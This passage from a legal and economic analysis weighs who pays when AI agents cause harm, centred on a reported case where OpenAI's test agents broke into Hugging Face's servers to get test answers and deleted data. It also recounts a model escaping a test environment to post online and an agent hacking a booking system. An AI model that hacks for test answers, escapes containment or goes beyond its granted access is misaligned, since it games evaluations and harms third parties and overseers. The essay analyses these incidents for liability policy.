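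Respondeat superior would also support a claim against OpenAI if courts extended it to software. The agents broke in to get answers to a test OpenAI had set, so the break-in was within the scope of their task, and it would not matter that it surprised everyone. Hugging Face would have to show that a human employee doing the same thing would have committed a civil wrong. An employee who knowingly broke into another company's servers would have violated the hacking statutes, and the agents' written reasoning suggests that some of them recognised the access as unauthorised.

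The remaining rules offer less. American product liability and the main grounds of the AI LEAD Act require a sale or distribution. OpenAI sells GPT-5.6 Sol, but it did not sell the copies used in the test. If a carmaker's engineer hits a pedestrian while testing a car with modified brakes, the pedestrian would normally sue for negligent driving or testing, even if dealers sell the same model. The EU directive gives companies no claim and does not apply to products placed on the market before 9 December 2026.

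Hacking is also one of the risks that might make running such a model abnormally dangerous, so unforeseeability would not defeat that claim. But the rule covers only physical harm, and Hugging Face would also have to show that the risk remains high despite reasonable care. OpenAI's own findings about its product controls make that difficult to show.

### Changing one fact at a time

Each of these variations changes one fact and leaves the rest as they were:

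- **An individual's data:** the agents delete the only copies of voice recordings that a retired teacher in Lyon keeps on Hugging Face as a hobby, and she sues.
- **A sold model:** a security firm has bought the model from OpenAI and is running the same tests on its own computers.
- **An open model:** OpenAI has published the weights for anyone to download, and a stranger removes the safety training and runs the tests.
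- **An unrelated act:** the agents break into Hugging Face to mine cryptocurrency, which has nothing to do with the tests.

The table gives the likely result of a claim against OpenAI. The row on the EU directive assumes that the breach and any release of the model came after the December deadline. The rows on the borrowed duty, the AI LEAD Act and respondeat superior assume that courts or Congress have adopted those proposals.

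| Rule | Actual breach | Individual's data | Sold model | Open model | Unrelated act |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negligence today | Probably fails: financial loss | Possible, if data count as property | Probably fails: financial loss | Probably fails: financial loss | Probably fails: financial loss |
| Negligence with a duty borrowed from the hacking statute | Good claim | Good claim | Depends on what OpenAI told the buyer | Doubtful | Good claim |
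| Hacking statutes | Fails unless staff knew | Fails unless staff knew | Fails unless staff knew | Fails | Fails unless staff knew |
| American product liability | Fails: no sale | Fails: no sale | Probably fails: financial loss | Probably fails: financial loss | Fails: no sale |
| EU directive | Fails: claimant is a company | Probably fails: model not released in the EU | Fails: claimant is a company | Fails: claimant is a company | Fails: claimant is a company |
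| AI LEAD Act | Fails: no distribution | Fails: no distribution | Possible, if companies can sue | Doubtful | Fails: no distribution |
| Respondeat superior for software | Good claim | Good claim | The buyer is the likelier principal | Fails: OpenAI is not the principal | Fails under section 7.07 |
| Abnormally dangerous activity | Probably fails: no physical harm | Unlikely, even if data count as property | Fails: OpenAI is only the seller | Fails: OpenAI does not run it | Probably fails: no physical harm |

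Selling the model has a limited effect on the position under negligence, but it changes the evidence. The warnings of May and June came from OpenAI's network, so the security firm would know about them only if OpenAI passed them on. Hugging Face could then argue that OpenAI was careless in failing to warn the firm, its customer, and that the firm was careless in how it contained the model. Hugging Face would still need the borrowed duty to recover a purely financial loss from either company.

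OpenAI is in the strongest position in the open-model variation. The stranger, not OpenAI, chose the task and ran the model, so he is both the principal and the person carrying on any dangerous activity. The remaining claim against OpenAI is negligence in publishing the model. Ramakrishnan thinks it much less clear that a victim should have a claim when the developer installed safeguards and somebody else removed them. OpenAI could hardly argue that the removal was unforeseeable, since people often retrain open models to remove their refusals, but it could argue that a reasonable developer may still publish an open model.

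Proof would also be harder. In the actual breach, OpenAI had records of what its agents did. A victim of the stranger might be unable to show which model he used, because a downloaded model doesn't send logs to its developer. Even if she identified him, he might have no assets she could collect.

### The retired teacher and the EU directive

The teacher's claim under the EU directive looks as though it ought to succeed. She is an individual, she did not use the recordings for work, and the directive expressly covers the destruction of data. (If the agents had only copied the recordings and posted them online, she would have no such claim. They did copy and post some private material in July, which Ritti (2026), in *OpenAI agent breach strains IP rules built around human conduct*, treats as a question of intellectual property law.)

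The directive covers only products that a company has placed on the EU market or put into service there. OpenAI never released the research model, and nothing suggests that it first used the model in the EU. Selling the model there would solve this problem for the teacher, but in the sold-model variation the claimant is Hugging Face, which cannot claim under the directive because it is a company. Neither change alone therefore gives anyone a claim. If OpenAI sold the model in France and a customer's copy deleted the teacher's recordings, she would have a strong claim for the cost of restoring them, unless OpenAI could establish the development-risk defence.

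She might do better in an American court, although it is uncertain whether deleting data damages property. In *America Online v. St. Paul Mercury* (2003), a federal appeals court held that data were not tangible property under an insurance policy. A judge in a negligence case need not follow a ruling on a policy's wording. Losing one's only recordings is also at least closer to losing a box of tapes than to losing a business opportunity.

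### Mining cryptocurrency instead of finding answers

If the agents break in to mine cryptocurrency, respondeat superior under section 7.07 goes from one of Hugging Face's best claims to a failed one, because the act no longer serves the task, even though the damage and OpenAI's precautions are the same. The agents' purpose hardly matters for negligence, because the isolation was supposed to prevent unauthorised access for any purpose. It makes no difference to abnormal danger, which depends on the activity of running hacking agents and not on why they hacked.

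Yao's proposed test distinguishes the two situations by whether a chain of steps leads from the assigned goal to the harmful act. In the actual breach, the AI's assigned test led to a search for answers, and that search led to Hugging Face's servers, so the break-in was an unauthorised means to an assigned end. No such chain leads to the mining, so it counts as a frolic.

Yao's scheme then moves liability from the user to the developer, as the maker of a defective product. That works when the user and the developer are different parties, but here OpenAI is both. It would escape liability as the user and, because it has not distributed the product, might escape as the developer too.

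Supporters of vicarious liability can avoid this by dropping the test in section 7.07. Lior would treat everything the agents do as part of their work. Huberman would ask whether the harm was characteristic of deploying them, and few harms could be more characteristic of a hacking agent than an unauthorised break-in, whatever the purpose of the break-in. The answer might be different if OpenAI had asked the agents to summarise medical papers. Huberman's test and negligence would both be less favourable to Hugging Face, because few people expect such a program to break into anything.

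### Whether past incidents make the next one foreseeable

OpenAI called the July breach unprecedented, but Independent Tribune reports that more frequent incidents could make it easier to argue that such breaches are foreseeable. Cameron concludes that "foreseeability looks materially different the second time around", noting that OpenAI itself said in its announcement that it expects compromises by AI agents to become more common.

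Courts judge a developer by what it could have known when it acted, so the dates matter. Several warnings were public before July 2026:

- In November 2025 Anthropic disclosed that state-sponsored hackers had used its Claude model in an attempt to compromise American government systems, as Porcaro recounts. This showed what models could do when people directed them to attack.
- In April 2026 Anthropic reported that an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, told to try to escape from a test environment, had done so. Cameron stresses what came next, which nobody had assigned: the model reached the open internet and posted material on public channels.
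- The UK's AI Security Institute had found that models such as GPT-5.6 Sol were increasingly able to carry out long hacking operations with many steps.

Together these come close to describing the July breach. They would help Hugging Face more than the incidents that became public after it. Anthropic's models had been entering other companies' systems since April, but Cohen and colleagues date Anthropic's disclosure to about the start of August. Meta has also said that one of its models hacked another company during a test. Neither disclosure is evidence of what OpenAI should have foreseen in July, though both are evidence against any developer that runs a similar test now.

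The Learned Hand test shows how this works. Suppose that a break-in would cost outsiders $5 million and that better monitoring costs $50,000 per test (all figures are invented). If a sensible developer would have put the chance of a break-in at 1 in 1,000, the expected loss is

0.001 × $5 million = $5,000,

and doing without the monitoring is not careless. If the reported incidents raise that estimate to 1 in 20, the expected loss is $250,000, and leaving it out is careless. The danger itself may have been the same all along.

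Under the traditional rule on dog bites, an owner was strictly liable only if he knew that his dog was dangerous, usually from an earlier bite. That bite counted only against an owner who knew of it, whereas a published AI incident puts every developer on notice. An incident that a company keeps to itself counts mainly against that company. LASST's complaint relies on this kind of private knowledge, alleging that OpenAI knew that hundreds of agents were running amok without proper safeguards, according to Law360's *OpenAI Knew AI Was Rogue Before Hugging Face, Suit Says*.

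The incidents did not all reveal the same risk, so later defendants have some room to argue that they could not have foreseen theirs. Meta blamed its breach on an outside testing company, which had given the model internet access by mistake. A developer who learned from this to check its settings could still be surprised by a model that gets out through an unknown flaw. Axios reported that a user in Australia asked an AI agent to get a place in a full fitness class, and the agent allegedly hacked the booking system and removed someone else. That incident is a warning to people who run ordinary assistants as well as to companies that test hacking tools.

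Past incidents affect the other rules differently. They can defeat the development-risk defence in the EU directive, because a published report of a defect is good evidence that the defect was discoverable. They can help a claimant who relies on abnormal danger to show that running such models is highly dangerous, but the claimant must also show that better precautions would not remove the risk. They do not help a respondeat superior claim under section 7.07, where foreseeability does not matter. Under the hacking statutes, repeated incidents make it easier to allege wilful blindness, but they do not prove that anyone knew of a particular break-in.

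Yao adds that general foreseeability does not settle who should pay. If OpenAI and the security firm both know the model may escape, each can say the other should have stopped it.

Foreseeability does not solve Hugging Face's main problem either. Most of the claims in the table fail because of the type of loss, the type of claimant or the lack of a sale, and further similar breaches would not change any of these. More incidents would mainly help claimants whose harm the law already covers, such as a patient injured when a break-in shuts down a hospital's equipment. Even then, they help only with kinds of danger that somebody has already reported, so the first person hurt by a new kind still has to persuade a court that the developer should have foreseen it.

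## What each rule pays a developer to spend on safety

Liability rules can affect a developer long before anyone sues, because a developer that expects to pay for accidents has a financial reason to prevent them. Economists have a standard model of how strong that reason is under each rule. The model covers only financial motives, leaving out conscience and, in its simplest form, reputation.

### The standard model

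*Economic Analysis of Accident Law* (Shavell, 2002) begins with accidents that only the injurer can prevent. The goal is to minimise the injurer's spending on precautions plus the expected harm that remains. Suppose a developer is about to release a model that could cause a $1 billion disaster, and can choose among three levels of testing. The dollar figures and probabilities in these examples are invented unless a source is cited.

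| Spending on tests | Chance of disaster | Expected harm | Total cost | Developer's cost under strict liability | Developer's cost under negligence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2% | $20m | $20m | $20m | $20m |
| $4m | 1% | $10m | $14m | $14m | $4m |
| $10m | 0.5% | $5m | $15m | $15m | $10m |

The middle level is best because the first $4 million of testing prevents $10 million of expected harm, but the next $6 million prevents only another $5 million.

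Under strict liability, the developer pays for both the tests and any disaster, so it bears the total cost and spends $4 million. Under negligence, it pays for a disaster only if it took less than reasonable care. If the court sets reasonable care at the middle level, the developer again spends $4 million, because spending less exposes it to a $20 million expected bill and spending more gains it nothing. Both rules therefore lead to the same precautions, but the remaining $10 million of expected harm falls on the developer under strict liability and on the victims under negligence.

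Negligence works this well only if the court knows what the tests cost and how much they would have reduced the risk.

Courts also cannot see every precaution. Shavell's example is that a court will probably never find out how often a driver looks in the rear-view mirror. Similarly, a jury can learn whether a developer ran a particular test, but is unlikely to learn how carefully its staff read the odd results. Under negligence, the developer gains nothing from precautions that no court will examine, whereas under strict liability it gains from any precaution that works. This is a strong argument for strict liability in AI, because so much AI safety work depends on noticing something strange.

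The negligence column is also calculated as if a careless developer pays for every disaster. But victims must show that the carelessness caused their disaster. Skipping the tests raises the risk from 1% to 2%, so half of a careless developer's disasters would have happened anyway. The victims can show only a 50% chance that testing would have saved them, which falls just short of the "more likely than not" standard. If a court applied that standard rigidly, the developer would pay nothing and save $4 million by skipping the tests.

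Rulings such as *Zuchowicz* can avoid this result by letting a jury infer causation. Herbosch suggests borrowing another solution from medical malpractice, where some courts award damages for a "loss of chance", in proportion to the probability that the doctor's mistake made the difference. In the example, the careless developer would pay half of the $1 billion, and its expected bill would be

0.02 × $500 million = $10 million,

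which is still enough to make the $4 million of tests worthwhile.

### Developers that cannot pay

Suppose the developer owns only $300 million. A $1 billion judgment then costs it no more than a $300 million judgment would. Under strict liability, taking no precautions costs it

0.02 × $300 million = $6 million,

while the middle level of testing costs it

$4 million + 0.01 × $300 million = $7 million.

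The developer therefore skips the tests. Under negligence, the same tests cost $4 million and remove its entire $6 million liability, so it runs them.

Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, proved that, in general, strict liability stops producing proper care before negligence does as a company's assets shrink. This is because taking care eliminates liability under negligence but only makes it less likely under strict liability. In the example, a developer runs the tests under strict liability only if it owns more than $400 million, and under negligence only if it owns more than $200 million.

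Ramakrishnan treats this as a major reason to prefer negligence for AI. Under negligence, but not under strict liability, a company's lawyers can also tell its managers that following good practice might save the company from ruin.

But the advantage has a limit, as Ramakrishnan's own example shows. A developer with $5 billion in assets faces a 2% risk of causing $200 billion in damage. It can cut the risk to 1% for $10 million, to 0.5% for $50 million or to 0.1% for $200 million. The $200 million programme is easily the best for society, but under strict liability the developer would choose the $10 million one. Its expected cost would be $60 million, including $50 million for the 1% chance of losing all its assets.

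Ramakrishnan argues that negligence would give the developer a significant incentive to adopt either of the better programmes. That is right for the $50 million programme, if it would satisfy a jury, because $50 million is less than $60 million, but it is doubtful for the $200 million one. Even with no precautions, the developer's expected loss is only 2% of $5 billion, or $100 million, so the threat of losing its assets cannot by itself make spending $200 million worthwhile. If a jury would insist on the best programme, the developer might therefore choose the cheapest.

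A developer that already faces ruinous claims has even less to lose. Ramakrishnan worries that such a company might gamble on a dangerous new model in the years between a disaster and the judgment, hoping to earn enough to survive.

### Insurance and the AI exclusions

Insurance could solve the problem, but the companies that most need it have little reason to buy it. If the developer with $300 million bought $1 billion of cover, 70% of the premium would pay for losses it would never bear itself. Shavell shows that such companies may rationally buy too little insurance or none.

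A legislature could require developers to carry liability insurance. A fair premium for the $1 billion would be $20 million if the developer ran no tests and $10 million if it ran the $4 million tests. The developer would then test, because its total cost would be $14 million instead of $20 million. This works only if the insurer can check whether the tests were run. Otherwise the premium is the same either way, so the developer saves $4 million by skipping the tests, and the insurer expects this and charges $20 million.

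Weil and colleagues suggest lower premiums for developers that meet safety standards. They also give two reasons AI is hard to insure. Insurers normally rely on claims being independent, but many businesses use the same few models, so a single flaw could produce thousands of claims at once. The largest losses could also reach hundreds of billions of dollars.

Some insurers have instead begun to withdraw cover for AI. In November 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that AIG, Great American and W. R. Berkley had asked American regulators for permission to exclude AI-related claims from some policies. Berkley's proposed exclusion applied to any actual or alleged use of AI. AIG said it had no plans to use its exclusions at that time. In January 2026 Verisk, which drafts standard policies for much of the American industry, introduced optional wording for general liability policies that excludes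 injuries arising from generative AI.

Insurers sometimes exclude a risk only because they have too few past claims to price it, so these exclusions are not good evidence that AI is unusually dangerous. Their effect on safety depends on who loses the cover. A rich developer that has to pay its own claims may become more careful. A small company that uses an AI agent to answer customers may instead go bankrupt, leaving the victim unpaid, and no insurer will have inspected its safeguards.

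### Whether to release the model at all

In the examples so far, the developer always releases the model. Suppose instead that the developer can pay damages in full and expects to earn $9 million from the model, before paying for tests or damages. The lowest possible total cost is $14 million, so releasing the model would leave society $5 million worse off. Under strict liability the developer bears all of that cost, so it doesn't release the model. Under negligence it spends $4 million on tests and releases the model to earn the $9 million, unless it expects a jury to find the release itself careless, as Ramakrishnan thinks a jury could.

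Now suppose the model also brings $8 million of benefits to people who pay the developer nothing. The total benefit is then $17 million, and releasing the model makes society $3 million better off. The developer's own figures have not changed, so under strict liability it still keeps the model back unless a subsidy makes up the difference. Under negligence it releases the model, which is now the right result.

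Some of these outside benefits come only later. Herbosch points out that using AI now can make future systems safer, as with self-driving cars, but present customers will not pay for that improvement.

Strict liability can also change which customers a developer serves. Ramakrishnan expects a consumer chatbot to create more liability than an equally profitable service for businesses, because some of the chatbot's users will have mental-health problems. A developer might then concentrate on businesses, even if its chatbot helps far more people than it harms.

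The argument that strict liability prevents harmful releases also depends on the developer's wealth. A developer with only $300 million expects to earn $9 million from releasing the model untested and to lose $6 million in liability, so it releases the model. If there are no outside benefits, this leaves society $11 million worse off. Under negligence, the developer would at least have run the tests.

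### Hazards that nobody has found

In the standard model, the developer knows the risk, but developers often don't know the risks from emergent behaviour. Suppose an AI model may contain a hidden hazard with an expected cost of $10 million, allowing for the chance that there is no hazard. Finding and fixing it would cost $5 million, so the search is worthwhile for society.

| Rule | Developer's expected bill if it does not search | Does it search? |
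|---|---|---|
| Strict liability for all harm | $10m | Yes |
| Liability only for risks the developer already knew about | Nothing | No |
| Negligence, with a duty to investigate | $10m | Yes |
| Respondeat superior for software | $10m × the chance that the act is within scope | Only if that chance is above 50% |

A developer that is liable only for risks it knows about does better by not looking for more. It saves the $5 million, and someone else bears the harm. Courts try to avoid this by asking what a reasonable developer should have known, but this works only if they accept that a reasonable developer would have searched. That may be hard for the claimant to show if nobody had yet described the hazard. But jurors tend to think after an accident that people should have foreseen it, which gives developers some reason to search more widely than the law requires.

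The EU directive's development-risk defence covers only undiscoverable defects, so it gives developers a reason to use existing tests but much less reason to invent new ones.

American strict liability for abnormally dangerous activities is narrower than the rule in the table's first row, so a developer may pay nothing for harm from a hazard unrelated to what makes the activity dangerous.

Under respondeat superior, a 70% chance that a court would place the act within the scope of employment makes the developer's expected liability $7 million, so the developer searches for the behaviour. At a 20% chance, expected liability falls to $2 million and the developer does not search. An AI agent's strangest acts are the least likely to fall within scope, so this rule gives developers the least reason to look for the behaviour that is hardest to foresee.

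### Liability as a reason not to look

Ramakrishnan's worry that lawsuits discourage testing applies to every kind of liability, and to disclosing dangers too. A test report can help a victim prove that the model injured her. It can also show that the company knew of the danger, which may lead to punitive damages. Lawsuits over toxic chemicals have long given manufacturers the same reason to avoid research.

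This weakens even strict liability, because victims still have to prove what injured them. Suppose that, without the developer's own research, only three in ten victims of the hidden hazard could prove their case. The developer's expected damages if it doesn't search fall from $10 million to $3 million, so it no longer spends $5 million on the search. It has even less reason to search if doing so would lead only to a partial fix. Suppose the fix removes half the danger, and the test report lets every remaining victim prove her case. The developer would then pay $5 million for the search and $5 million in damages, compared with $3 million if it had never searched.

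The same motive can influence how a company releases a model. A downloaded model sends its developer no logs, so a cyberattack is harder to trace to a downloaded model than to a hosted one. This gives a developer worried about lawsuits a reason to publish the weights, even if doing so is more dangerous. Strict liability does not correct for this, but Ramakrishnan thinks negligence partly does, since a jury can find the choice of release careless.

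Galasso and Luo (2024), in *Product Liability Litigation and Innovation*, provide some evidence that disclosure affects the risk of a lawsuit. The US Food and Drug Administration normally publishes reports of harm involving medical devices, but between 1999 and 2019 it also collected reports on 100 categories of device in a separate system that it kept from the public. Galasso and Luo found that whether reports were public significantly affected the likelihood of litigation.

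Before Ramakrishnan's article appeared, *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) had argued the opposite, that thorough records protect a responsible developer because it can use them to prove that it took care. The paper cites research on the nuclear industry in which judges, lawyers and insurers agreed that good risk-management records can reduce a company's liability and make insurance and finance easier to obtain. Aviation is a similar example, since makers of aircraft software must document their work from start to finish and the industry has continued to innovate.

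These comparisons are less reassuring than they seem because regulators require nuclear operators and aircraft makers to test and keep records, so those companies cannot protect themselves by staying ignorant. Ramakrishnan is concerned that AI developers face no comparable requirement. Records also mainly help companies whose tests go well, and a company must decide whether to run a test before it knows the result.

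A developer can be careless by failing to investigate, but the claimant must then show what the missing tests would have found. Ramakrishnan argues that the developer's knowledge would still matter under strict liability, because it would increase punitive damages and perhaps a jury's award for pain and suffering. Evidence of causation would also cost the company more under strict liability, because it could no longer defend itself by showing that it had been careful.

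Legislatures could change the calculation directly. Ramakrishnan suggests several penalties for a developer that has wrongfully injured someone:

- extra damages if it did not discover and disclose the harmful incident, or at least take reasonable steps to do so
- extra damages if it had not employed competent, independent experts to investigate that kind of risk
- personal liability for its officers and directors if it caused a catastrophe without having employed such experts.

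Extra damages would make it more expensive for a developer to remain ignorant of risks, but they cannot deter a company that could not pay the ordinary damages anyway. Personal liability would apply to the people who make the decisions, but their wealth would cover very little of the harm from a catastrophe.

Ramakrishnan concludes that liability is not enough and that officials or independent experts need legal powers to make sure developers look for dangers. In a 2024 article for the *Wall Street Journal*, Ramakrishnan had instead argued for regulating AI through tort law, partly because highly dangerous capabilities, which were emerging by 2026, had not yet appeared.

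### Evidence from other industries

Economists have measured the effect of liability mostly in manufacturing and medicine. *Product Liability, Research and Development, and Innovation* (Viscusi and Moore, 1993) compared large American manufacturers in the 1980s and estimated that liability costs, at their average level in the sample, raised research and development relative to company size by 15%. The effect was positive at low and moderate levels of liability but negative at very high levels. However, the study compared different companies at one time. A company that launches many new products might have both a large research budget and expensive insurance, without the insurance costs causing the research.

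Changes in state law provide a better test. Galasso and Luo had earlier combined patent records with the dates on which American states limited doctors' liability for malpractice. According to the Cato Institute's summary, the data covered 1985 to 2005. *Does Tort Reform Actually Stifle Medtech Innovation?* (Crotti, 2016) reports that medical device patents fell by 14% in states that passed such laws, with especially large drops in fields with many malpractice claims, such as surgery and orthopaedics. Doctors in those fields sometimes adopt a new device to protect themselves from lawsuits, so a lower risk of being sued can reduce demand for safer technology.

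Galasso and Luo's 2024 study examines what companies do after being sued. It follows 45 leading medical device makers from 1995 to 2020. According to the Cato Institute's *Product Liability Litigation and Innovation*, the study covers 37 groups of federal lawsuits against 16 of these companies, which together include 215,483 individual cases.

The lawsuits lasted about seven years on average. During that time, the defendants became about 40% less likely to apply for approval of a new product in the same category. Competitors also introduced fewer products in that category, but the drop was smaller. The decline did not spread to other categories, the companies' patenting did not slow, and product introductions recovered soon after the lawsuits ended. Devices introduced during and after the lawsuits were safer than earlier ones, judging by reports of deaths and injuries and by the content of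 the companies' patents.

This is fairly good evidence that lawsuits can redirect innovation towards safety without stopping it. It is harder to say whether patients gained overall, because some may have needed a device that arrived several years late. AI companies may also respond differently, because a developer can update a chatbot overnight, while a new medical device often needs regulatory approval.

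These studies compare more liability with less, not strict liability with negligence, so they cannot show which of those two rules gives AI developers better incentives.

### Safety changes after lawsuits

AI companies have improved their safeguards after families sued them. Character Technologies announced new self-harm protections in October 2024, the month Garcia filed her lawsuit, and in November 2025 it barred users under 18 from open-ended conversations with its characters. OpenAI introduced parental controls soon after the Raines sued.

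The timing suggests that the lawsuits mattered, but not how much. In September 2025 the Federal Trade Commission began an inquiry into companion chatbots and bereaved parents testified before the Senate, and in October California enacted a law on such chatbots. Publicity and political pressure could have produced the same changes without any risk of damages, and the companies may already have been planning some of them.

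Tesla's record is similarly unclear. In December 2023, while the *Benavides* lawsuit was pending, the company recalled about two million cars to strengthen Autopilot's checks on drivers, but the recall also followed an investigation by the federal road-safety regulator.

Lawsuits can also improve safety by bringing out information. Ramakrishnan cites studies finding that reputational damage can deter a company more effectively than the money it loses in court, and research showing that claimants' lawyers have helped start car recalls. If reputation matters this much, the tables above understate what a developer with few assets has to lose.

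A lawsuit may also delay a repair. Galasso and Luo report that lawyers advise companies to think carefully before redesigning a product during litigation, because the change might help prove the original was defective. In California, this risk is greater under strict product liability than under negligence.

### Sharing the cost between developer and deployer

Both the developer and the deployer can often prevent an accident. Suppose a shop uses an AI agent to handle purchases, and the agent's mistakes cause $10 million of expected harm to outsiders each year. The developer could prevent $3 million of it by spending $2 million on better training. The shop could prevent $4 million by spending $1 million on purchase limits and human approval. Both precautions are worthwhile because each costs less than the harm it prevents.

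If both companies are strictly liable and split the damages equally, the shop saves $2 million by spending $1 million, so it adds the limits. The developer saves only $1.5 million by spending $2 million, so it takes no precautions. Both take precautions only if the developer's share is between about 67% and 75%. A court that divides the damages according to a general sense of fairness could easily set a share outside that range.

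The companies could correct the mistake by contract. With equal shares, better training would save the shop $1.5 million, so the shop could pay the developer $1 million to provide it and both would gain. Such a deal is realistic for a large retailer but less so for a small shop that has to accept the developer's standard terms.

Under negligence, the exact shares matter much less. Shavell shows that when two parties can prevent an accident, each will take proper care if the courts set both standards correctly, because a party that alone is careless will alone be at fault. If the other party is careful, a careless developer saves $2 million but faces an expected bill of $6 million, and a careless shop saves $1 million but faces an expected bill of $7 million.

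The position changes if one company cannot pay. *When does product liability risk chill innovation?* (Galasso and Luo, 2019) examines what happened after Vitek, a maker of jaw implants, filed for bankruptcy in 1990. Patients sued DuPont, which had supplied Vitek's polymer. Silicone suppliers faced similar lawsuits over breast implants. Alarmed suppliers, who earned little of their revenue from implants, withdrew from the whole implant market.

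Patents for other kinds of implant then fell by 36% relative to patents for other medical devices. Innovation in polymers did not fall noticeably, even at DuPont. Galasso and Luo estimate that the lost devices cost society at least $4.1 billion a year, without subtracting any benefit from fewer faulty implants. In 1998 Congress exempted suppliers from liability if they had no part in designing or making the implants, and patenting gradually recovered four to five years later.

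Galasso and Luo say the same thing could happen in AI, because large companies supply a general-purpose input to many small ones. A model developer that had to pay the damages owed by every bankrupt start-up might refuse to serve medical start-ups. That would mean fewer accidents but also fewer useful medical tools.

An AI developer can often correct the fault that caused the harm, whereas DuPont could do little to make a jaw implant containing its polymer safer. Herbosch therefore favours holding developers responsible in most cases, but would hold users responsible when they understand a system's limits and ignore them, as when a doctor knows a diagnostic tool's error rate but relies on it blindly. Lior similarly told Axios that the leading developers are often best placed to bear the main responsibility, and that companies hosting or deploying a model may share it if their choices contributed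 to the harm.

Users and deployers also need a reason to be careful. In 1994 Congress exempted the makers of small aircraft from product liability claims once a plane was 18 years old. Economists later found that accidents became less likely when a plane passed that age, and that pilots and owners took more care. An exemption like this would be riskier for AI because the shop in the example can limit what its agent buys but cannot retrain the model. Under a complete exemption, liability would give the developer no financial reason to retrain it either.
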